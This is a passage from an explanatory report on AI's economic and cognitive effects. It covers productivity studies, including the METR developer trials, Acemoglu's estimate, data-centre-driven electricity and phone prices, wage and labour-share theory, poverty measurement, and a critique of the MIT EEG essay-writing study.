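The best-known workplace evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it to different agents at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who did not yet have it in the same month. This rules out explanations such as a seasonal fall in difficult questions, but the company didn't choose at random when most agents got the assistant.

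Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners and less skilled agents gained about 30%, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The researchers think the assistant, which was trained on past chats, passed on the methods of the best agents.

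During outages of the assistant, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had probably learned from its suggestions. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found a deficit when they took AI away after a short session of fraction problems.

A field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), had more mixed results. With AI, customer service agents identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and got higher ratings. But AI didn't detectably reduce how often customers came back with the same problem. It also appeared to disrupt the routines of the best agents.

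Across many occupations, AI usually raises productivity on single tasks by 20% to 60% in controlled studies and by 15% to 30% in real workplaces, according to a review cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Gains may be smaller at work because researchers tend to choose self-contained tasks, while employees deal with interruptions, unclear instructions and colleagues.

### Programmers who were slower than they thought

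In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. On those tasks, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

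The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The METR trial was small, and its participants knew their code unusually well, so AI had less to contribute. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) tested 96 Google engineers on a complex task and found that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. The METR slowdown applies to tools from February to June 2025 and is a poor guide to newer ones. The participants' mistaken self-reports matter more today, because much of the evidence on AI at work still consists of people's own estimates.

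METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The table shows how AI changed the time the tasks took, with the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data).

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
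| From August 2025, ten of the original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the second trial does not establish a speedup. METR thinks these numbers probably understate how much AI helped, because the trial missed some of the people and tasks that stood to gain most. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by declining. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

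One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a programmer has one such task and nine others that each take ten hours without AI and nine with it. AI would cut the total time by 25%, from 110 hours to 83. If the programmer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the researchers would measure a saving of only 10%, from 90 hours to 81.

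The first trial may have had the same problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. In the second trial, programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took, and one finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

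*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and estimates time savings of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and programmers. METR believes that programmers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. People's refusal to work without AI suggests that they value it, but doesn't prove that it makes them faster, since the 2025 participants also liked their tools and were wrong about the effect.

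### Why firms see less than their workers do

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or 2.25% in the United States. About half of the expected gain would come from producing more (0.8%) and half from employing fewer people (0.7%).

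Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely with the wording of the question and the kind of firm surveyed. The US Census Bureau's figure was 18% in December 2025. Many firms that use AI use it lightly. The executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that use was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

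Executives may also overestimate the gains. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance chiefs and other executives, who estimated that AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. When the researchers instead calculated productivity from the executives' answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment, the gain was about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. They think the gap probably reflects delays before better work brings in revenue, and quality improvements that do not yet show up in sales. But METR's programmers also overestimated their gains, and delayed revenue cannot explain their error.

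AI can save workers time without raising their firm's output. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours of a 40-hour week drafting documents, and AI cuts this by 30%. She saves three hours, or 7.5% of her week. If she spends one of those hours checking the AI's drafts and another polishing documents that were already good enough, she has one hour left, or 2.5% of her week. The firm's output rises only if she spends that hour on work a client wants.

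*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard in which chatbot users reported saving about 2.8% of their working time in 2024. That is about one hour in a 37-hour week. Employers cannot easily turn such small, scattered time savings into lower costs, and official records showed no change in these workers' hours or earnings.

Other steps in the work can also limit output. A team that writes code twice as fast will not release software twice as fast if the same two people still have to review the code. The time saved may also go into work of little value. In a survey published in May 2026, METR therefore asked people separately how much AI had increased their speed and how much it had increased the value of what they produced.

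Revenue can be a misleading measure of output. If AI makes every translation agency faster and competition forces all of them to cut prices, customers benefit but revenue per employee may not change. But an agency that uses AI to win clients from a rival increases its own revenue without necessarily adding anything to the economy. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses revenue per employee to compare large American companies from 2016 to 2025, and finds that those that adopted AI more deeply did not consistently do better. Outside the technology sector, less productive companies may also have had more reason to adopt AI.

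AI's productivity gains may take time to appear. A firm that retrains its staff and redesigns its work spends hours on things no customer buys, so its measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, and researchers at the New York Fed (2026) use it to explain why AI's benefits may come late. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly credit AI for productivity improvements when they present their results to investors, but those presentations are also meant to impress shareholders.

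### Acemoglu's calculation and its inputs

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published an estimate that became a standard argument for expecting modest effects. He used a result called Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks a little cheaper, then

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu put the share of tasks exposed to AI at about 20% and assumed that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks. AI would therefore affect about 4.6% of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23).

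For the cost saving, he averaged an early result from the customer-support study and one from an experiment on writing tasks, which gave a 27% saving on labour. Labour made up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost would fall by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. The result is

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

a gain of 0.66% over a whole decade. In the published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu treats this as an upper limit, because the early trials tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success.

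Other economists have used the same framework with different numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated in 2024 that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, as Baslandze and colleagues report. The low end is close to Acemoglu's estimate spread over ten years. In a later study cited by Yotzov and colleagues, Misch and colleagues estimated that AI would raise productivity in Europe by 1.1% over five years, about three times Acemoglu's annual rate.

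The table shows how sensitive the formula is to its inputs. The inputs in the right-hand column are illustrative, not Aghion and Bunel's own, and produce a result near the top of their range.

| Input | Acemoglu, 2024 | Illustrative higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 65% |
| Share of those worth doing with AI | 23% | 80% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 45% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 53.5% |
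| **Gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **12.5%** |

Each of the three higher values is at most about three and a half times Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them, so the result is almost 19 times as large.

AI progress since 2024 has made Acemoglu's first three inputs out of date. The 20% came from judgements about 2023 models. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) point out that newer models can complete much longer software tasks. The 23% is the most outdated. It came from a study of image-recognition systems, which firms often had to pay to adapt to each use, whereas one general-purpose model can serve thousands of uses. Carollo and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year.

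The 27% saving came from AI that suggested or drafted text. Agents that complete whole tasks could save more, but most published trials tested older tools, so it is less clear how much agents save in a typical workplace. Labour's share of the cost does not depend directly on what AI can do.

Even with higher inputs, the formula has limits. Hulten's theorem works best for small changes, and Acemoglu's calculation covers cheaper ways of doing existing work. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he gives too little weight to other ways AI could raise productivity, such as creating new tasks. Faster research may be the most important omission. Carollo and colleagues write that AI already appears to be speeding up research and development, citing protein research with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. A discovery that improves medicine or energy could raise productivity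 in ways that a 27% saving on writing tasks does not capture.

Acemoglu's 0.66% is therefore no longer a credible upper limit on how much AI could raise productivity. The actual gain over the next few years may still be close to that figure if firms keep using AI as lightly as they did in the 2025 surveys.

### A building boom is not a productivity gain

US labour productivity rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth in the third quarter was equivalent to 4.9% a year, the fastest since 2020. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% average between 2007 and 2019 but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

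US productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025, and Brynjolfsson attributes at least some of the increase to AI. In February 2026, he argued that the economy was moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Carollo and colleagues think the increase mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They think AI has contributed little so far, but they expect it to have large and lasting effects eventually.

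The timing favours Carollo's explanation for the years before 2024, but it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI since then. A small effect would also be hard to detect because revisions to the productivity figures can be larger than the effect itself. The bureau first estimated productivity growth for the year to the third quarter at 2.1% (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It later revised that figure by 0.3 points, more than four times the annual effect in Acemoglu's calculation.

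AI has affected the economy more visibly through spending on data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026).

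Imports explain most of the difference. When an American company buys a server from Taiwan, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing directly to US GDP. Furman assumes companies import 75% of what they spend on the boom, which leaves a quarter of the 1.3%, or about 0.3%.

The stock market has had a similar effect, because people whose shares have risen spend more. Together, the building boom and the rise in share prices have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. In Furman's model, a reversal of both would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

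None of this requires AI to make anyone more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction even if nobody ever uses it. A productivity gain lets people produce more in the same hours, and it lasts after construction stops. Furman's estimate leaves out such gains. He thinks they have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Higher productivity tends to make goods cheaper, but the AI boom has made memory chips more expensive, and the New York Fed reports that manufacturers are passing the cost on to buyers of consumer electronics. Carollo and his colleagues judge that AI's effects on prices have been large enough to raise overall inflation. Households can therefore face higher prices before they receive any benefit from AI's use. In July 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve proposed indicators for checking whether AI was still affecting the economy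 mainly through investment or had begun to transform jobs and productivity. They saw only limited signs of a broad transformation.

### What this means for the claim of impoverishment

If everyone's income rose by the 0.66% in Acemoglu's calculation, a household with an income of $80,000 a year would have about $530 more a year after a decade. A gain of 12.5% would give the same household $10,000 more a year.

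Mass replacement of workers would itself raise productivity. If AI took over a tenth of all working hours and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 11%. No rise like that has appeared in the US figures, which is further evidence that AI has not yet replaced workers on a large scale. If AI did most jobs, output would be very high, so any poverty would come from how people divided that output, not from a shortage.

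Slow productivity growth would not necessarily protect workers. An employer can replace a worker with an AI system that costs only slightly less, but the savings would be too small to lower prices much or create other jobs. Acemoglu expects both small productivity gains and a net loss of routine jobs.

Higher productivity makes higher living standards possible, but it does not determine who gets them. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the think tank EIG (2026), treats the size of AI's productivity gains as a separate question from how they are divided between workers, owners and income groups. US output per hour rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly compensation, including benefits, rose 0.7%.

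## Can people become poorer while AI makes the economy larger?

Workers can become poorer in a growing economy if their share of its income shrinks faster than the total grows. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and the labour share is 60%, so workers receive $60 billion. AI then raises output by 10%, to $110 billion, while the labour share falls to 54%. Workers now receive

0.54 × $110 billion = $59.4 billion,

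which is 1% less than before. The owners of capital go from $40 billion to $50.6 billion, a gain of 26.5%. With 10% growth, workers as a group lose income only if their share falls below about 54.5% (60 ÷ 1.10).

| Growth in output | Labour share falls from 60% to | Change in workers' total income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | −9.1% |
| 10% | 54% | −1.0% |
| 10% | 57% | +4.5% |
| 30% | 54% | +17.0% |

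A 1% fall in total pay can include much larger losses for some workers. If one worker in 20 lost half their pay, and those workers had earned the average wage, total pay would fall by 2.5%. It would fall by only 1% if everyone else's pay rose by about 1.6%.

Many households also own some capital, often through a pension fund. In the $100 billion economy, a household that got just 4% of its income from capital would become slightly richer, provided its wages and capital income changed in line with the averages. But in the United States, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of all shares. The serious form of the poverty claim therefore depends on both a falling labour share and concentrated ownership.

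### When automation raises wages and when it lowers them

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes two opposite effects of automation on demand for workers in models of this kind. The displacement effect reduces demand because machines take over workers' tasks. The productivity effect increases demand because lower costs let the economy produce more, and some of that extra output still requires people.

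In the simplest version, every task receives an equal share of spending. The labour share is then the share of tasks that people do, and

average wage = output per worker × share of tasks that people do.

If people do 60 of 100 tasks and AI takes over six, their share of the tasks falls from 60% to 54%. If their share of income falls in proportion, the average wage falls by 1% when output per worker rises by 10%, but by 9% when output per worker rises by only 1%. Slow productivity growth therefore does not necessarily protect workers.

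New tasks that only people can do can raise wages. If four such tasks appear, people do 58 of 104 tasks, or 55.8%, and the same 10% rise in output per worker now raises the average wage by about 2%. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) adds that new tasks raise wages only if they need a lot of labour, and that fast enough automation can displace workers even while new tasks appear.

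Pay can rise while the labour share falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than lower them, because automation can increase output by more than it reduces the workers' share. They estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They calculate that the labour share is still above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise pay.

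The proof assumes a competitive economy, in which firms cannot keep the savings as profit. It also concerns the average wage, so it is consistent with large losses in particular occupations. The historical figure, like past employment growth, is weak evidence about AI that can do nearly everything.

### If AI can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024) model that more extreme case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, work is divided into small tasks of differing complexity, and AI takes over increasingly complex ones.

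Korinek and Suh find that wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in capital such as machines and buildings. Workers who lose their tasks compete for those that remain. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever. If large-scale automation outpaces investment, labour becomes too abundant and wages can fall long before AI can do everything. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and AI reaches it, they find that wages collapse.

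Wages collapse because employers can use AI instead. If AI can do all of a bookkeeper's work equally well for $2 an hour, an employer has no reason to pay her more than that, however rich the economy has become, unless customers insist on a human. Amodei's "general labor substitute" describes this case. In a more hopeful version of the model, AI speeds up productivity growth, and returns to both workers and owners rise. Resources that nobody can produce more of, such as land, would limit that growth and could make the fall in wages worse.

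Economic theory supports neither the claim that AI must make workers poorer nor the claim that growth will always benefit them. The outcome depends mainly on whether enough valuable tasks remain that people do better or more cheaply than AI.

### Electricity bills

Living standards also depend on prices. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an overview for the US research organisation NBER, Korinek suggests that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. Energy has started to become relatively more expensive, but the effect on household bills has been modest so far.

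One way data centres raise those bills is by increasing demand, so that grid operators have to call on more expensive power plants, which raises the wholesale price for everyone. *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), estimates that data centres had raised US wholesale prices by 6.9% by 2025, and by 15% in northern Virginia. About half of the extra money paid to generators goes to plants that were cheap enough to run anyway, which is a gain for their owners.

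Wholesale power makes up about half of the retail price of electricity, according to Kay, Kilian and Taylor's *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*. A 6.9% rise in wholesale prices would therefore raise retail prices by about 3.5% if suppliers passed all of it on.

Households also help pay for new power lines. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that a Cornell University study put the infrastructure costs linked to data-centre growth at $8.25 billion in 2025 across four major US grids. Data centres paid 38% of this, and most of the remaining $5.13 billion fell on residents. Spread evenly over the country's roughly 130 million households, $5.13 billion would be about $40 each a year. But CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share.

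But a large new customer can also lower other people's bills, because it helps pay for existing power lines and equipment. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) found that between 2015 and 2024, doubling data-centre capacity reduced household electricity prices by 3.5%. Analysts at the consultancy Brattle estimate that a large new user could lower other customers' rates by as much as 6% or raise them by as much as 9% (Roberts, *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, 2026). Most of the difference depends on matters that regulators control, such as whether the new customer must pay a minimum bill.

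Two other studies examined household electricity prices. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) describes a study of data from 2010 to 2024. The estimated increase was larger at investor-owned utilities, and customer-owned cooperatives showed no increase. Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026) describes a study of 385 data centres and 42 utilities by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, who attributed about 4% of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025 to new data centres.

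The effect of data centres on household electricity costs could grow. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas for completion by 2030. In their model, the extra cost to households depended on where companies built new gas plants and how regulators divided transmission costs.

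The table converts these estimates into a monthly bill for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Where a study gives only a percentage, the table uses the average US price in July 2026, 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Change in monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* | A doubling of capacity, 2015–2024 | About −$6 |
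| Nordqvist | Data centres added at 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | +$1.70 |
| EconoTimes | Entry of data centres, 2010–2024 | About +$4 |
| Kay and colleagues | National wholesale effect by 2025, if fully passed on | About +$6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Projection for Texas in 2030 | +$9 to +$19 |

The studies that found small or negative effects mostly cover years when the grid had more spare capacity, so they may be a poor guide to 2026. But all of these estimates count every kind of data centre, including those that store email and stream films, so AI itself contributed less to past price rises than data centres as a whole did.

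Much of the recent rise in electricity bills has causes other than AI. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University, lists growing demand along with spending on ageing grids, wildfires and extreme weather, and swings in natural gas prices.

The pressure is stronger in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States from New Jersey to Illinois. Its wholesale power cost $37 per megawatt-hour (46%) more in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier, Utility Dive (2026) reports. Data centres accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9% of the total price, through payments that keep power plants available for peak demand. Even if all of that were new, it would explain less than a third of the increase. But the $10.48 leaves out data centres' effect on electricity prices and transmission costs. It also includes payments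 based on forecast demand, so customers are already paying for data centres that companies have not yet built.

Sanders's claim that AI "is driving up electric bills" is therefore plausible for some regions, but AI is not the main reason American bills have risen. Electricity is also a small part of most budgets. Kay and colleagues expect data centres to add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to annual US inflation in 2030 under plausible assumptions. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, that is $20 to $65. Poorer households spend a larger part of their income on electricity, so higher prices would affect them more.

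### Phones and computers

AI has raised the price of electronics more visibly. Data centres need the same kinds of memory chip as phones and laptops, and AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of the available capacity, according to forecasts from the market research company IDC. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. IDC also expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027, with no relief for buyers before the second half of 2028.

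Those averages overstate the price rise for any given phone. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. As GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out, the average would rise even if no model changed its price, because cheap phones make up a smaller share of shipments. IDC's figures imply an average of about $455 in 2025. If phones under $200 cost $150 on average, and average prices within the cheap and expensive groups stayed the same, the shift alone would raise the overall average to about $577, accounting for roughly half of the increase IDC forecasts.

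The shift is still a loss for people who can afford only a cheap phone. A buyer with $150 to spend isn't helped if the price of a $700 phone has risen by less than the average suggests. IDC also expects every major brand to raise prices by 10–30%, though it often revises its forecasts. In August, for example, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, expected a larger fall in this year's sales than the 14% IDC forecasts now.

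### What people get from free chatbots

Most people pay nothing for AI assistants, so income and GDP leave out most of their value to users. Economists call the value that people get beyond what they pay consumer surplus. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it by asking 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum of money. The researchers picked each person's sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated how many users would keep access at each price, and hence the average payment users would need:

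$124.50 a month × 115 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

*What is generative AI worth?*, an update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. It has grown since March because the number of users rose, while the average value per user fell slightly.

The $124.50 average is a poor guide to the typical user, because half of users would have given up access for about $11. The average is much higher because 12% refused even $500. Each of them counts as $500, the highest value the method allows, so together they account for about $60 of the $124.50. If all 115 million users valued AI at the median, the annual total would be about $16 billion.

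The answers were also hypothetical, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues note that their total does not subtract possible harms such as lost expertise. But the cap and the one-month period may make the estimate too low.

For a typical American user, the benefits and costs may be similar. The benefit is $11 a month, while the electricity bill rises by perhaps $2 to $6 and a phone that costs $227 more adds about $6 a month over three years. The comparison is rough because the phone prices are global averages and the electricity estimates cover all data centres. Someone who never uses a chatbot pays the higher prices without this benefit. Even a heavy user who values AI at $500 a month does not receive that value as income that could go towards rent.

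### Poorer countries

A smaller share of jobs is exposed to AI in poor countries than in rich ones. In May 2025 the ILO estimated that about a third of jobs in high-income countries, and 11% in low-income ones, were in occupations exposed to generative AI. In 2024 the IMF, using a broader measure, estimated 60% for advanced economies and 26% for low-income countries. Many people in poor countries farm or trade informally, and chatbots can do little of that work. This also limits how much these people can gain from AI as workers.

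Lack of internet access further limits the gains from AI. In 2025, 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. For many people without a computer, a cheap phone is the only way to get online, so the memory shortage could widen the gap. AI could be especially valuable in places with few doctors or teachers, but only if people there can access it.

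The UN Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse poorer countries' long period of catching up with richer ones, but this is a projection. Researchers have observed the gap in internet access and some changes in outsourced work, neither of which shows that AI has made a country poorer. Call-centre jobs have fallen worldwide, while the Philippine outsourcing industry has reported growth.

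Poorer countries could still lose income, because many of them earn money abroad by having cheaper workers, and AI that costs even less would remove that advantage. Most of the profits would go to companies in the United States and China. An American tax on those profits would not help a former call-centre worker in Manila unless the American government sent some of the money abroad.

### Would poverty statistics show it?

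Research on employment, pay, electricity and device prices does not show how many people, if any, AI has pushed into poverty. A poverty rate is the share of people whose household income is below a set line, and several features of poverty statistics make them slow to show an effect.

The US Census Bureau publishes each year's poverty figures the following September, so the official rate for 2026 is due in September 2027. Someone who loses a job in October may still have earned enough that year to stay above the poverty line. Many poor countries survey household incomes or spending only every few years. India, for example, published no official survey of household spending for any year between 2011–12 and 2022–23.

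Official US poverty figures may miss the people who have shown the clearest signs of harm from AI so far. These figures are based on the combined income of everyone in a family, so a graduate who cannot find a first job and lives with well-paid parents is not officially poor. Small effects are also hard to detect, because a change of 0.3 percentage points in the US poverty rate, or about a million people, could come from sampling error.

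Many European countries use a relative poverty line, usually set at 60% of median disposable income. This can give misleading results if AI changes the median. Suppose the median is €30,000, which puts the line at €18,000. If AI lowers wages and the median falls by 5%, the line drops to €17,100. A pensioner living on €17,500 then stops counting as poor, even though their income hasn't changed. If AI raises only the incomes of the top tenth, neither the median nor the poverty rate changes.

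Taxes and transfers can prevent lower wages from causing poverty. In slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek proposes using part of the extra output to compensate workers. In the $100 billion economy, owners gain $10.6 billion and workers lose $0.6 billion, so a tax of about 6% on the owners' gain would cover the workers' total loss. If the loss fell on the one worker in 20 whose pay halved, fully replacing their lost pay would take $1.5 billion, or about 14% of the owners' gain.

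Either sum is affordable in principle, but governments would have to collect the money from owners who can move profits abroad, then get it to the right people. Existing systems do this only in part. Most US states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks, and graduates who have never worked generally don't qualify. The official US poverty rate excludes taxes, tax credits and food aid, so it wouldn't reflect much of the help a government gave. The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure counts all three.

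## What do the best-known studies of AI and thinking show?

People who say that AI weakens the mind usually cite one of three studies from 2025: an essay-writing experiment at MIT, Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people, or a survey of office workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. The studies suggest that people put less effort into a task when they use AI, and remember less of what they hand in. None of them tracked whether people's ability to think declined over time.

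### Essays with ChatGPT, with Google and without help

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions. The participants were students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* They had 20 minutes per essay to answer questions such as "should we always think before we speak?"

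ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them accurately. Neither result is surprising, because it is hard to quote a sentence someone else wrote, and a student who credits ChatGPT with half the essay may be right. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) make the point about authorship in a detailed critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They also doubt that reciting one sentence is a good test of learning, since understanding the argument matters more. Kosmyna's team also asked participants about their arguments, but did not report the answers.

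Kosmyna and colleagues use the term "cognitive debt" for the possible long-term harm of relying on AI, and argue that mental activity fell as people used more outside help. The quoting results don't fit that pattern well, because search engine users also had outside help but quoted their essays about as accurately as people who had none.

### What weaker brain connectivity can mean

Each student wore a cap of electrodes that recorded tiny voltage changes from the brain, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, which is roughly how much the signal at one electrode helps predict the signal at another. They did this separately for slower and faster rhythms (the theta, alpha and beta bands). Students without tools had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, followed by search engine users and then ChatGPT users.

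Kosmyna told Scientific American that higher connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It can mean that someone is deeply engaged, but also that they are thinking inefficiently or feel overwhelmed. Stanković and colleagues add that differences in attention, strategy or motivation could produce the same readings. The recordings also cover only the task itself, so they don't show whether people who used AI became less able to think without it.

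The ranking of the three groups also varied by frequency band. In some bands, ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than search engine users, and in the beta band they had more "significant connections" than students without tools. A significant connection in this study is a link that was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of them does not measure overall brain activity.

### Small groups and up to a thousand tests

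Eighteen people per group is few for a study that makes so many comparisons. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study would need about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups (comparable to a Cohen's d of about 0.5). That standard is strict, but even at the more usual 80%, the same calculation gives roughly 100 people, nearly twice as many as took part. Small studies miss real effects, and they tend to exaggerate the ones they detect because only unusually large differences reach statistical significance.

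The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. If ChatGPT made no difference at all, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 50 significant results:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50

Kosmyna and colleagues write that they corrected for this where they made multiple comparisons. But they do not state how strict the correction was, so readers cannot tell how many of the reported connections would remain statistically significant after a proper one.

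The critique also lists inconsistencies in the preprint. The preprint says 55 people finished the experiment but analyses 54, without explaining why. One figure refers to a group that switched from no tools to a search engine, but the experiment had no such group. The discussion section reports higher satisfaction among students without tools, although their ratings were always lower than those of the search engine group.

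Most of these criticisms concern missing or muddled information, which makes the exact results unreliable but isn't evidence that the true effect is zero. People probably do work less hard on an essay that ChatGPT is largely writing for them.

### Eighteen people switch sides

The more alarming claim, that the effect lasts after people stop using ChatGPT, depends on a fourth session for which only 18 participants returned. In that session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools, and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. All of them wrote about a topic they had already written about in an earlier session.

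The former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose when they wrote unaided, but not to the level of the students who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this shortfall as under-engagement. Practice is another explanation, since someone writing a fourth essay without help has had time to get used to it, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time in the experiment. Stanković and colleagues therefore suggest adding groups that keep the same tool while returning to a familiar topic.

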